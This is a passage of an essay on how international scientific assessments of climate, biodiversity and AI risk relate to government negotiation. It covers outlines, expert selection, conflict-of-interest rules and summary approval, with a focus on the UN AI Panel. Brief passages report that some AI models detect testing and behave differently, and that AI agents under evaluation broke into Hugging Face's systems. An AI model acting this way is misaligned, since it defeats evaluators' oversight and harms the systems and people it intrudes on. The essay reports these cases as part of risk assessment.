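# How an international scientific assessment of AI risk should connect to political negotiation

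## What a scientific assessment does for negotiators, and where governments can take part

A scientific assessment is a report in which experts judge what existing research shows on a question that governments face. They weigh the published studies against one another and state how sure they are of each finding, but run no new experiments. Governments have commissioned assessments of climate change, species loss, damage to the ozone layer and, since 2023, artificial intelligence (AI), usually when a negotiation was under way or expected.

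The best-known assessments, from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), run to thousands of pages. Few delegates read that much, so most rely on the summary for policymakers, a short official version of the report. For climate and biodiversity assessments, governments must approve this summary before it is published. Other assessments are expert-owned, meaning that the authors decide the content and governments may comment but cannot block it. Both existing international assessments of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time) are expert-owned, and people who work on the question disagree about whether that was wise.

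### Why negotiators want a shared assessment

A government that dislikes a proposed rule can attack the rule or the facts behind it. If every delegation brings its own experts, the two arguments become hard to separate. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) calls shared scientific understanding a necessary precondition for progress on climate, biodiversity and radiation, though not a guarantee of it. "Necessary" is probably too strong, because all three fields had an assessment and we can't see how the negotiations would have gone without one. It is easier to accept the weaker claim that arguing from the same document helps.

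States with few experts of their own need a common report more than others do. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN AI Panel, 2026), most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess frontier models. Without a common report, their delegates would have to rely on the developers or the developers' home governments.

Officials who have spent months on an assessment also take what they learned into other meetings. Pouget and colleagues therefore consider the work of reaching consensus politically valuable in itself.

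### Policy-relevant against policy-prescriptive

Nearly all assessment bodies promise to inform policy without recommending it. The IPCC (2010) describes its information as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", and the UN AI Panel has adopted almost the same phrase. For example, an assessment may report that AI developers design most of the safety tests for their own models, while medicines and aircraft go through independent testing. It may also set out what independent testing of AI would cost and what it would catch, but the delegates decide whether a treaty should require it.

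The line between science and policy is hard to hold. In reviews of IPCC reports, governments disagreed about where science stops as well as about climate policy. The UN climate convention commits its parties to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate, and in 2001 IPCC authors drew a chart, later known as the burning embers, whose colours deepened as rising temperatures brought worse effects. They wanted governments to decide where danger began. A reviewer for the US government objected that the chart came close to prescribing policy because it implied that science could support such a judgement. Other reviewers thought the chart was too conservative about when the danger would start. When the authors revised the chapter for the next report, a German reviewer asked them to engage more closely with the two-degree target, which was then gaining political support.

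The UN AI Panel has already run into the same difficulty. In its first report, published in July 2026, the panel promises to avoid prescription but then writes, about the languages and cultures that AI serves badly, that "Proactive investment is needed." That sentence is advice, even if few delegates will object to it.

### Credibility, relevance and legitimacy

David Cash, William Clark, Ronald Mitchell and colleagues supplied the usual vocabulary for judging assessments in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003). They argued that science is more likely to influence action when its audience finds it credible, salient and legitimate at the same time. The definitions are fullest in a working paper from the year before, by Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*:

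- Credibility: the audience believes that the work meets scientific standards.
- Relevance (their word is "salience"): the work bears on a decision that the audience has to make, and arrives in time for it.
- Legitimacy: the audience believes that the process was fair and took account of the interests and circumstances of everyone concerned.

All three are judgements by particular people, so a report that is credible in one country can lack credibility in another. Most delegates cannot check the science themselves, so they rely on signs such as who wrote the report, which organisations backed it and whether outside interests influenced it.

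Strengthening one of these qualities can weaken another. In the 1990s scientists produced a Global Biodiversity Assessment, intended mainly for the parties to the UN biodiversity convention. The parties had little interest in the questions it covered and largely ignored it. If they had set the questions themselves, the answers would have been more relevant, but a sceptic could have said that politics had shaped the science. The qualities do not always conflict. Critics complained that the early IPCC had too few scientists from developing countries, and recruiting more of them promised both a fairer process and better knowledge of those regions.

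Cash and colleagues add that each quality has a threshold. A report that falls below the threshold for legitimacy, for example, will fail however good its science is. This is plausible, but their original case studies dealt with groundwater in the US Great Plains, El Niño forecasts, crop research and North Atlantic fisheries, all quite different from a treaty negotiation between rival powers. They also don't explain how to balance the three qualities: "We have yet to identify a successful formula for this balancing act." The three terms are most useful for diagnosing what went wrong with a given report.

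### Six points at which governments can act

Governments can influence an assessment at six points. They can set the assessment body's mandate, which fixes what it may study and for whom. For a particular report, they can agree the outline, choose or nominate the experts, comment on drafts, and approve the summary. Once the report is out, they decide whether a negotiating body takes it up formally, merely notes it, or ignores it.

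Five bodies come up repeatedly below. The IPCC has assessed climate research since 1988 and has 195 member governments. IPBES, the intergovernmental platform on biodiversity and ecosystem services, does similar work in its field and copies much of the IPCC's structure. The ozone panels are three groups of experts who advise the parties to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on substances that destroy the ozone layer. One panel covers science, another environmental effects, and the third technology and economics. The International AI Safety Report covers the risks of general-purpose AI. The UK commissioned it after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as chair. The UN AI Panel has 40 experts and covers the opportunities of AI as well as its risks.

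| | IPCC | IPBES | Ozone panels | International AI Safety Report | UN AI Panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Governments, through two UN bodies and the IPCC's own plenary | Governments, in plenary | Parties to the Montreal Protocol | About 30 governments at Bletchley; the UK commissions | UN General Assembly |
| Outline | Governments agree it | Governments agree it | Parties pose questions; panels plan the report | Chair and writers | The Panel |
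| Choice of experts | Governments and observer organisations nominate; an elected bureau selects | Governments and others nominate; an expert panel selects | Parties appoint the chairs, who recruit most authors | The UK chose the chair; governments nominate advisers only | Secretary-General proposes 40 names; General Assembly appoints |
| Review of drafts | Governments and experts comment | Governments and experts comment | Experts review; governments have no veto | Government nominees give technical feedback | No government round in the mandate |
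| Approval of the summary | Governments, line by line | Governments, in plenary | None | None | None |
| Reception | UN climate talks | UN biodiversity convention | Meetings of the treaty's parties | AI summits | Global Dialogue, a yearly UN meeting on AI governance |

Approval is only one of six places where governments can take part, though it gets most of the attention. The General Assembly cannot change what the UN AI Panel writes, but it appointed every member. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), it may also decide whether the Panel continues when it reviews the UN's wider agreement on digital technology. Governments can therefore give up the right to edit a report and still keep a good deal of power over the people who write it.

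Conversely, governments can be active throughout and still leave the conclusions to the scientists. In the UN's scientific committee on atomic radiation, governments supply data, commission reports and review drafts, but do not approve them. Pouget and colleagues doubt that this would suit AI, because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee has only 31 member countries. They recommend that the UN build something closer to the IPCC, with governments deeply involved, and that a separate body of independent scientists report every year on the most advanced systems.

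The General Assembly chose otherwise. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the argument in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The developing countries wanted a modest channel for governments to guide the Panel's administration, and more say in nominating experts. The richer countries opposed any such channel because they feared political influence. Governments could not agree on detailed principles, so they passed a vague resolution that did not settle how the Panel would get its rules of procedure. In Cash's terms, the developing countries had good reason to worry about legitimacy, and the richer countries had good reason to worry about credibility.

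### Why frontier AI is harder to assess than climate

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sketches an IPCC-like commission for frontier AI and predicts that it would struggle with a thin research base and with politicisation. Both problems are familiar from climate assessment, but they are worse for AI, which also has problems of its own.

The most obvious difference between AI and climate change is the speed of change. The concentration of carbon dioxide in the air rises by less than one percent a year, so most of a six-year-old climate report still holds. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, systems can handle tasks three to eight times as long by the time the next annual report appears,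 and a six-year IPCC cycle would span at least ten doublings. Governments therefore face what the Panel calls an "evidence dilemma". They need evidence before they act, but by the time they have it they may be too late.

Companies also hold much of the evidence. Private firms produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, and government experts mostly see the test results that developers choose to share. Climate scientists, by contrast, work largely from public measurements and peer-reviewed papers. An AI assessment limited to peer-reviewed papers would miss everything that firms keep private and much of the newest research, which researchers often publish before peer review. Recruiting people from the firms adds knowledge but reduces trust in the assessment. Four of the UN AI Panel's 40 members have their main jobs at large US technology companies, so Oweke doubts that governments can keep the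 Panel free of industry influence.

Even with full access, assessors would lack agreed measurements. AI has no unit comparable to a degree of warming, which means the same thing in every country. Assessors have only a changing collection of tests, and developers design many of the safety tests themselves. Tests also become outdated quickly. The best score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026, and once several models score near the top, a test can no longer rank them. Some models were trained on data that included the answers, and some can detect that they are being tested and behave differently.

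Experts disagree about how soon the gravest AI risks could arrive, as well as how large the effects would be. The International AI Safety Report (2025) recorded that some experts thought severe dangers to public safety were decades away, while others expected that they could arrive within a few years. A negotiator can do little with the average of those two views, and new evidence only partly narrows the gap. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a short paper on the incident, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The paper separates what happened from what more capable agents might do later. It neither predicts a severe loss of human control nor treats the uncertainty as a sign that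 control will last. That seems the right way to report such a disagreement, though governments still have to decide how much risk they will accept.

Rivalry between the leading states makes these problems worse. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters and China about 15%, so the two governments best placed to supply evidence are also each other's main competitors. Rivals in climate diplomacy mostly argue over data that anyone can inspect. In AI, a finding that a capability is dangerous may also show a competitor that it is worth having, so a government could reasonably hesitate to share the tests behind the finding. The General Assembly's resolution leaves out the most sensitive part by limiting the UN AI Panel to non-military matters. The Panel interprets this as excluding autonomous weapons, as well as the malicious use of chemical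 and biological technology wherever that concerns the military.

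## Setting the mandate and choosing the experts

A government that wants to keep a subject out of an assessment has its best chance before the authors start work. Once a chapter exists, delegates have to dispute its evidence, which they avoid if the topic never reaches the outline. The choice of experts also matters, because they spend most of their time judging which studies to trust, and different people would judge differently.

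### How the IPCC agrees an outline

Governments take part in an IPCC assessment from the start. They decide to produce another report, comment on the IPCC chair's paper setting out a vision for it, and elect a new Bureau, which leads the scientific work. Getting from that election to an agreed outline takes about fourteen months, according to Hughes's *A New Assessment Cycle*, which reconstructs the process from interviews and the IPCC's archives.

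The main event in those months is a scoping meeting of up to a week, at which experts draft the chapter headings and list topics under each. Governments, observer organisations and Bureau members nominate the participants, and the Bureau selects them. For the fifth assessment, 186 experts and government representatives took part. The Bureau sends the draft to governments, revises it after their comments, and puts it to a meeting of delegates. Under the IPCC's procedures (2013), the delegates decide whether to have the report at all and, if so, agree its scope, outline, schedule and budget.

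IPCC member governments go through a report's outline line by line, as they later do with its summary. The IPCC takes all such decisions by consensus (Union of Concerned Scientists, *Inside the IPCC 61st Plenary Meeting*), so a single delegation can hold up a chapter heading.

Delegates read the headings with the climate negotiations in mind. In 2009 the draft outline for the volume on cutting emissions had separate bullet points on how policies had worked in developed and developing countries. Switzerland objected that the line between the two groups was hard to draw. The Netherlands, the UK and Mexico wanted the authors to analyse levels of development. Saudi Arabia, which had an obvious interest in staying on the developing side, replied that the UN climate convention had already drawn the line. The delegates settled on a single bullet point that covered both groups "taking into account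 development level and capacity", which gave each side something it wanted.

Governments add topics as well as remove them. In 2017 the experts' draft for a chapter on finance linked funding needs to the Paris temperature targets and national pledges. The agreed version dropped both references and added a bullet on investment needs in developing countries. China and Saudi Arabia had pressed for that subject to be included, while the European Union, Ireland and Germany had argued that mentioning it would be policy-prescriptive. Some attempts fail, as when China proposed deleting black carbon, or soot, from the outline on physical science but gave way after the US, the UK, Austria and Canada objected.

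Hughes describes the agreed outline as a form of contract between governments and the scientists who lead the report. Saudi Arabia tried to enforce it in 2018, when delegates were approving the summary of a special report on 1.5°C of warming. It objected to passages on national pledges because governments had deliberately kept pledges out of the outline. Such objections are uncommon, but the possibility of one gives authors a reason to stay within the outline.

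These disputes have continued. Third World Network reports that in August 2024 delegates negotiated late into the night over the title of a report on short-lived climate pollutants and over whether it should cover fine particles and hydrogen. In 2025 they disagreed about whether to include a volume on removing carbon dioxide directly from bodies of water. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) records concerns about whether the techniques were effective, scalable, legal and environmentally safe. Delegates accepted an outline only after agreeing to hold a separate expert meeting.

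Some of those concerns are themselves scientific questions. If governments drop a topic because they doubt the evidence, the assessors can't report how good the evidence is. For example, a delegation could easily ask an AI panel to leave out loss of human control on the grounds that it is speculative, and the report would then contain no judgement of how speculative it is.

Letting governments agree the outline still has advantages. Authors learn what negotiators need, and governments find it harder to disown a report whose contents they requested. But it takes time and, as the examples show, allows governments to avoid some topics.

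### How IPBES takes requests

IPBES begins a step earlier, by asking governments what they want to know. Its *Procedure for Receiving and Prioritizing Requests Put to the Platform* (2013) allows governments and the governing bodies of biodiversity treaties to send requests. UN bodies, scientific organisations, indigenous peoples, companies and campaign groups may send suggestions.

Each request must give reasons under ten headings, explaining among other things how urgent the matter is, which policy or process would use the answer, what others have already done, whether enough research exists to assess, and what the work would cost. Requests must arrive six months before the plenary, the meeting of all member governments. An expert panel and the IPBES bureau rank the requests and, twelve weeks before the meeting, send the ranking and an analysis to the governments, which then decide.

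Parties to the treaties do use this route. In the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Programme of work of the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform*, the parties invited IPBES to consider a list of their requests. They also noted that the ideas due for discussion included a second global assessment and a study of ecological connectivity. The Global Biodiversity Assessment of the 1990s had failed partly because the parties had not asked the questions it answered, and IPBES has corrected at least that problem.

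An AI body could borrow the form with little change. The most useful heading is probably the one on policy processes, because a government that asked for "an assessment of AI and security" would have to name the negotiation it was for. The experts could also reply that too little published research existed. But if no government wants a risk examined, perhaps because their own companies create it, only outsiders will raise it, and their suggestions carry less weight. The body should therefore also have the right to choose some topics itself.

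### Who picks the authors

For the reports themselves, governments in both organisations nominate experts and the scientific leadership selects from among them. Under the IPCC's rules, the Bureau should aim for a range of scientific views, a spread of regions, a mix of newcomers and veterans, and gender balance. It may also pick people whom nobody nominated but whose publications it knows. Afterwards, it reports to the member governments on how far it met these aims.

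For its seventh assessment, the IPCC appointed 664 experts from 111 countries out of 3,771 nominees. Developing countries and economies in transition supplied 51% of them, up from 44% in the previous cycle, and the share of women rose from 33% to 46%. Two rich countries, the UK and the US, still supplied about a sixth of the total, with 59 and 55 experts respectively, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC’s seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south*.

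IPBES gives governments more control over who is selected. Its expert panel chooses the experts, but at least 80% of them must be government nominees. The rest may be nominated by scientific organisations and other stakeholders. The panel still has room to choose, since in its first large round IPBES selected over 500 experts from nearly 1,700 nominees.

Governments care a great deal about who leads an assessment because the leaders select the authors. US embassy cables published by WikiLeaks describe the IPCC election of 2008, when the US had a candidate to co-chair the working group on climate impacts. The other co-chair was likely to be an Iranian scientist, and the US did not want to share the post with Iran. American diplomats enlisted the IPCC's chair before the meeting and approached at least six delegations, promising to consider their preferences in return. The American was elected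 alongside an Argentinian. According to one cable quoted by Hughes, having a US co-chair "significantly bolsters U.S. interests on climate change".

The co-chair's government normally pays for and hosts the office that runs the working group from day to day, and it benefits because its delegates hear about problems before others do. This does not prove that the science suffered. The American co-chair, Christopher Field, was elected to lead scientists from many countries, and each volume still had to pass expert review. But anyone designing an assessment should expect lobbying wherever a few elected people choose the other experts.

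### How the General Assembly designed the UN AI Panel

In September 2024, the General Assembly promised an AI panel and a dialogue on AI governance as part of an agreement called the Global Digital Compact, but it did not settle how either would work. Costa Rica and Spain chaired the talks on these details from January to August 2025, and the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* (2025) lists five readings of the first full draft alone. Two questions recur in the successive texts: who would choose the members, and how governments could reach the Panel.

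| Text (2025) | Who would choose the members | How governments could reach the Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Elements paper, 28 February | A selection committee oversees open nominations | The Global Dialogue may suggest topics |
| Zero draft, 19 March | Secretary-General appoints 20 experts; Assembly elects 40 advisers | The elected advisers contribute to reports |
| First revision, 15 May | A committee of 20, half elected by governments, appoints 40 members | A "Plenary on AI" meets twice a year and gives input |
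| Second revision, 4 June | Secretary-General recommends a closed list of 40; Assembly appoints | One dialogue a year with the Assembly |
| Third revision, 24 June | As before, with at most two per nationality | Up to two dialogues a year |
| Fourth revision, 17 July | As before, but at most two per affiliation replaces the nationality limit | Up to two dialogues a year |
| Resolution 79/325, 26 August | As before, with both limits, and "due consideration" for governments' nominees | Up to two dialogues a year |

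The zero draft divided the Panel into two groups. A smaller group of experts would have controlled all the reports, and a larger, elected group would have helped, according to *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025) by CADE, a civil society project that follows digital negotiations. Campaigners found this arrangement confusing. In ARTICLE 19's *Joint Letter on the AI Panel and Global Dialogue Modalities Resolution* (2025), they also asked for stronger protection against "corporate capture" and "state dominance".

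Governments came closest to a permanent role in the first revision of the draft resolution. According to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025), the proposed Plenary on AI would have been a subsidiary of the General Assembly. It would have discussed the Panel's work, given the Panel input, and elected half of the committee that appointed the Panel's members. The Plenary resembled those of the IPCC and IPBES, but it would have had no power to approve a text.

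Three weeks later, the draft no longer included the plenary or the appointment committee, and it now included the word "non-prescriptive", as CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) records. The Group of 77 and China, the developing countries' negotiating bloc, said that it could not support the draft and wanted member states to have the leading role in AI governance. Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), written from a human rights perspective, made the opposite objection, that the draft gave states too much control over appointments.

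The drafts don't show who asked for each change, but the sequence fits former negotiator Tony Oweke's account, in which the Global North refused the developing countries' request for a channel to the Panel. Instead, the Panel's co-chairs update the Assembly up to twice a year and hear its views, and the United Nations held a dialogue of this kind in 2026. The developing countries did better on nominations, where the final text restored a reference to candidates put forward by governments that the fourth revision had removed.

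The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 26 August 2025. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, said that the group had shown "considerable flexibility", while Denmark, for the European Union, stressed the Panel's scientific independence. Both statements appear in the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Besides ruling out military AI and policy prescription, the UN General Assembly's final text sets these main terms:

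- The 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years.
- No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may work for the UN.
- The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country.
- The Panel analyses existing research in one summary report a year, and may add thematic briefs.

At the IPCC and IPBES, the plenary sets the rules of procedure, so the loss of the Plenary on AI had practical as well as political effects. The Panel has no instructions on how to review a draft, what to do when members disagree, or whether it can remove a member. Its members have to work this out while writing their first report.

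Governments also tried to limit the influence of the UN's own agencies. Oweke, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, explains that agencies compete for mandates and shrinking donations, and sometimes give governments self-serving advice. Member states therefore did not want the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the Panel's secretariat, and asked the Secretary-General to draw on the whole UN system. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, that office coordinates the secretariat anyway, with staff from two other agencies. The secretariat is not allowed to direct the scientific work, and the UN does not review or approve the findings. Even so, an office that organises meetings and prepares papers for 40 part-time experts will have some influence over what they discuss.

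### From 2,600 applicants to 40 members

The open call ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and drew over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries. The Secretary-General recommended 40 applicants, 19 women and 21 men, from all five of the UN's regional groups, with backgrounds in universities, companies, civil society and engineering. The United Nations lists the selection criteria, which included expertise in AI, a range of disciplines and geographical balance, but does not explain how its staff weighed them against one another. Unsuccessful applicants and the governments that nominated them therefore cannot tell whether the reason was merit or balance.

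On 12 February 2026, the Assembly appointed all 40 people on the list by 117 votes to 2, in a recorded vote requested by the US. The US and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and another 72 of the 193 member states did not vote. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to the Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*.

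The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026) reports that the American representative called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said that the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. The Panel cannot regulate anything, so her complaint about regulation seems to concern what its reports might lead to.

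The US objected to the Panel "as currently constituted", but its stated reasons concerned the UN's role in AI more than the people on the list, so a different selection method would not have answered them. US opposition matters because most of the leading AI developers are American. A panel that their government opposes can read what the companies publish, but it will probably find it harder to get anything else.

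Other delegations used the debate to say what they expected:

- China asked the Panel to treat capacity-building, meaning help for countries with less AI expertise, as a "core issue".
- The UK urged the members to agree among themselves how they would use evidence and handle disagreement, and to publish the procedures.
- Uruguay, for the Group of 77 and China, regretted that there had been a vote at all.
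- Ukraine supported the Panel but had "serious reservations" about the expert whom Russia had nominated. Its representative said that this person helped to run a leading state-owned bank and might have a conflict of interest.

Ukraine's complaint had no effect because the Assembly voted on the list as a whole. A delegation that doubted one member could only accept all 40, reject all 40 or abstain. If governments are going to appoint experts, they need an earlier stage at which somebody examines objections to individuals, so that specific and possibly reasonable doubts don't become mere diplomatic gestures.

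### Conflict-of-interest rules

The IPCC had no formal conflict-of-interest policy for more than two decades. It adopted one in 2011, following recommendations by the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies. The IPCC group that drafted the policy considered the rules that international organisations apply to salaried staff, but decided that such rules would deter volunteer scientists.

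The IPCC's conflict-of-interest policy, last amended in 2024, separates conflict from bias. A person has a conflict if a current interest could significantly impair their objectivity or give anyone an unfair advantage. A strongly held opinion is only a bias, and the remedy is to put people with other opinions on the same team. This distinction would be useful for AI, where experts disagree widely about the gravest risks. A scientist who owns a lot of shares in an AI developer has a conflict, but one who has argued for years that advanced AI could kill everyone, or that this is nonsense, has only a bias.

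Before IPCC authors start work, they fill in a form about their jobs, consulting, research funding, investments and patents, and they update it every year. The leaders of the relevant working group evaluate the form. An author with a conflict of interest can resolve it by, for instance, selling an investment or staying out of certain discussions. If the conflict can't be resolved, the author normally cannot serve. The IPCC allows an exception for someone who can make a unique contribution and whose conflict is manageable, but a committee must then publish the conflict and the reasons for tolerating it.

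Outsiders cannot easily judge how well this works, because the IPCC keeps the forms confidential and eventually destroys them. In March 2013 its committee reviewed the forms of all 45 members of the IPCC's two elected bureaus and found no conflicts. Some committee members had earlier worried that the forms contained too little information. The finding may mean that none of the 45 had conflicts, or that the questions were easy to answer briefly.

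The UN AI Panel has far fewer rules on conflicts of interest. Candidates must disclose all conflicts when they are nominated, and members must keep doing so after appointment. In the second revision of the draft text, the UN General Assembly's negotiators only encouraged disclosure, but they specified "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts. In the third revision, they made disclosure compulsory and dropped those words.

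The resolution does not define a conflict of interest, assign anyone to review the disclosures, provide for recusal, or specify whether the public may see the disclosures. The United Nations maintains that disclosure and service in a personal capacity help to keep the Panel impartial. They might, but someone still has to act on a conflict after it is disclosed.

### Whether to seat industry experts

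Under the IPCC's rules, the four Panel members who work for large US technology companies would face a difficult conflict-of-interest review. The IPCC recognises a conflict where a person could gain directly and materially from a report's conclusions, and an AI company could lose a lot of money if an assessment found its models unsafe. The four might still qualify, either by staying out of the relevant passages or under the exception for unique contributions. But a committee would have had to review each case and publicly explain any exception it made.

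The limit of two members per affiliation helps only a little. It stops one company from dominating the Panel but does not limit the industry's total share of seats, so ten companies could still supply half the members.

The argument for including company experts is that they know things outsiders don't, because they have trained frontier models, seen safety tests fail and watched colleagues decide what to publish. An outsider reading a developer's account of its tests may not notice what is missing. Companies may also take a report more seriously if their own scientists helped write it.

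The benefit is probably smaller than it looks, because employees usually have to keep their employers' secrets. A company scientist on the Panel can say that a published claim looks implausible, but often can't say why. They may also hesitate to criticise their employer. Oweke notes that some of the companies have been accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their own staff. Even if all four behave perfectly, a government that dislikes a finding can cite their involvement as a reason to dismiss it.

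Excluding everyone on a company payroll would remove the easiest criticism of the Panel, but would not make it independent of industry. Companies fund much of the academic research on AI, and a professor who depends on a developer for grants or computing time may be as reluctant to offend it as an employee. The IPCC's form covers equipment and facilities as well as money, which would presumably include free computing. Excluding employees while ignoring such support would mostly improve the Panel's appearance.

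The Panel can get much of the developers' knowledge without giving their employees seats. The resolution lets it consult outside experts informally, so it could put written questions to developers and publish the answers. It could also recruit people who have recently left the companies and sold their shares. The ozone panels include experts from the industries they assess, but they work under a treaty whose parties have already agreed to phase out the substances those industries use. Governments have made no comparable agreement on AI, so it is safer to involve current employees of frontier developers only as witnesses and reviewers. If a panel does appoint them, it should publish their interests and exclude them from any judgement about their employer's products.

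### Signs that a mandate or selection is going wrong

Problems at this stage are easier to fix than problems in a finished report, and several of them are visible early.

- A topic disappears between the experts' draft outline and the agreed one, and nobody offers a scientific reason. Anyone can check this if the body publishes both versions.
- The body has a job that it lacks the means to do. In the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the UN AI Panel was to scan the horizon and give early warnings. The final resolution confines it to existing research, yet the UN still advertises it as an "early-warning system". Its thematic briefs can react quickly, but a panel without access to unpublished tests will usually hear of a danger after the developer does.
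- Governments campaign over the nationality of the leaders and say little about their competence.
- The list satisfies every quota but leaves holes in the expertise. A simple test is to take each planned chapter and ask which two members could spot a serious mistake in it. If there is no answer for the chapter on testing frontier models, regional balance will not help.
- Disclosure forms come back nearly empty, or nobody can say who would act on a full one.
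- A government whose companies hold much of the evidence rejects the body itself. More careful appointments are unlikely to win it over, so the assessors should find out early what those companies will still share and plan the report around it.

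## How governments approve a summary line by line

Once governments have agreed on an outline, IPCC authors write mostly on their own, and governments can only comment on the drafts. But in the final week, delegates from about a hundred countries go through the summary for policymakers sentence by sentence, and a sentence normally passes only when nobody objects.

### From first draft to final meeting

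The IPCC has three working groups, on physical science, on the impacts of climate change and on cutting emissions. Each writes its own volume, led by two co-chairs. Under the IPCC's rules a volume goes through five stages:

1. Experts review the first draft, normally for eight weeks. Governments receive a copy for information.
2. Governments and experts review the second draft for at least eight weeks, along with the first draft of the summary. Each government sends one combined set of comments.
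3. Governments alone comment in writing on the final draft of the summary.
4. Delegates approve the summary line by line at a session of the working group, with authors present.
5. The working group accepts the full volume, and a meeting of the whole IPCC then accepts the volume and its summary.

The co-chairs are responsible for drafting the summary. In practice, each chapter usually sends two of its authors to the drafting team, according to Hughes's *The Politics of Approval*, a study based on interviews, meeting records and observation. In the fifth and sixth assessments, the US, Germany and the UK supplied about a third of the drafters.

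Authors can tell from the written comments which parts of the summary governments will dispute. Before the 2014 session on cutting emissions, developed countries generally wanted the summary to stress present and future emissions, while developing countries wanted more about past ones. Each emphasis puts more of the burden on the other side. De Pryck notes in *Governmental Approval* that authors use the comments to find governments' red lines, and may censor themselves as a result before the session starts. Comparing the final draft with the approved summary would not reveal that kind of influence.

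Governments differ a good deal in how well they prepare. In a 2009 IPCC survey, nearly a third of the 19 developing countries and economies in transition that replied had not reviewed any product of the previous two assessments, compared with one in eight among developed countries. Because so few countries replied, Hughes thinks the survey probably overstates the share of developing countries and economies in transition that carry out a review.

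After the last comments arrive, the drafters have about two weeks to revise the text, and they do much of the work at the venue. Governments often receive the revised text only a day or even an hour before the session opens. Releasing it too early gives delegations time to build detailed positions against it, but if the co-chairs wait too long, the session begins with complaints about the lack of time.

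### Inside the approval session

A session is scheduled for about five days, and most run through at least one night. Delegations sit in alphabetical order, facing a screen that shows the text. The experts who wrote the passage under discussion sit on the podium beside the chair and explain what they have revised and which evidence in the chapter supports it. Delegates then ask questions or propose changes, the chair presses them for exact wording, and the experts state whether each proposal fits the chapter. When nobody asks to speak, the chair treats the silence as agreement and moves on.

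If a few delegations remain unhappy, the chair can send them to a huddle, an informal meeting with the authors at the back of the hall or in a corridor that may take minutes. If many are unhappy, the chair sets up a contact group, which meets in its own room and is led by two delegates, one from a developed and one from a developing country. This can take days. Delegates sometimes photograph a proposed wording and send it to their capital, or phone a minister for instructions. Whatever the group agrees goes back to the full meeting, where any delegation can reopen it.

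Much of the bargaining happens in these side meetings, which favour large delegations. Of the 177 countries that attended at least one of the synthesis report sessions Hughes examined, 59% typically had a single delegate, who cannot be in the hall and in two contact groups at once. After the interpreters go home, the work continues in English. Hughes also counted the interventions that the Earth Negotiations Bulletin recorded during the three working group sessions of the sixth assessment. The EU and its members, India, Saudi Arabia and the US made 59% of them. The count is weak evidence of influence, but it suggests that about 30 countries do most of the work on a text that is then adopted on behalf of all 195 members.

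### When one government objects

Formally, no single government can veto the summary. In principles agreed after the first assessment, IPCC members promised to "use all best endeavours to reach consensus" and, if they failed, to explain differing views and record them on request. In practice, the chair tries hard to avoid recording disagreement, and an objection usually leads to one of four results.

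- The authors and delegates reword the sentence. This is by far the most common outcome, and it often makes the text clearer.
- They move the material, either to another place in the summary or out of it, so that it remains only in the longer report.
- The IPCC records the disagreement. A footnote can name the dissenting governments, but delegates dislike being named and generally ask for a note in the minutes. In 2018, for example, the US had the minutes state that its approval of a summary did not mean it endorsed all the findings.
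- Delegates agree to delete the sentence or figure, as they did with several figures on country groups in 2014.

Which of these happens depends partly on how much time is left. Experienced chairs let delegates talk at length in the first days to earn their trust, then use the approaching deadline to hurry them. But a delegation can also use the deadline, by objecting repeatedly or reopening approved passages until it is two in the morning on the last day and deleting a paragraph is the quickest way to finish. Joanna Depledge, who has followed the UN climate talks for decades, said that negotiators who don't mind failure have "tremendous leverage" (Chemnick, 2018, *Oil kingdom and a 'high priest' stall action for 30 years*).

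### What authors can do about it

The authors' main power is to decide whether a change matches the chapter. De Pryck writes that the IPCC would face severe criticism if it accepted a modified statement without their consent. This gives them a strong defence against a sentence that misstates the evidence, but a much weaker one against deletion, because cutting a true sentence does not make the remaining ones false. An author can still argue that a deletion unbalances the summary, but that is a matter of judgement on which delegates can disagree.

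Authors can also threaten to leave. In 2014 governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice from the synthesis report. The philosopher John Broome, one of the authors, recalls that when he and his colleagues threatened to resign, the delegates became "suddenly more cooperative", and the two sides agreed on a text the next day. The threat worked because the delegates wanted a report with scientists' names on it. The same threat would not sway a government that preferred no report. Other authors have published what governments removed, which lets scientists see the missing material but does not restore it to the report.

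Stubbornness can also hurt authors. In the mid-1990s, the economics volume of the second assessment put a higher monetary value on a statistical life in rich countries than in poor ones. Developing countries would not accept this, and the working group needed an extra session to finish its summary.

### Approval, adoption and acceptance

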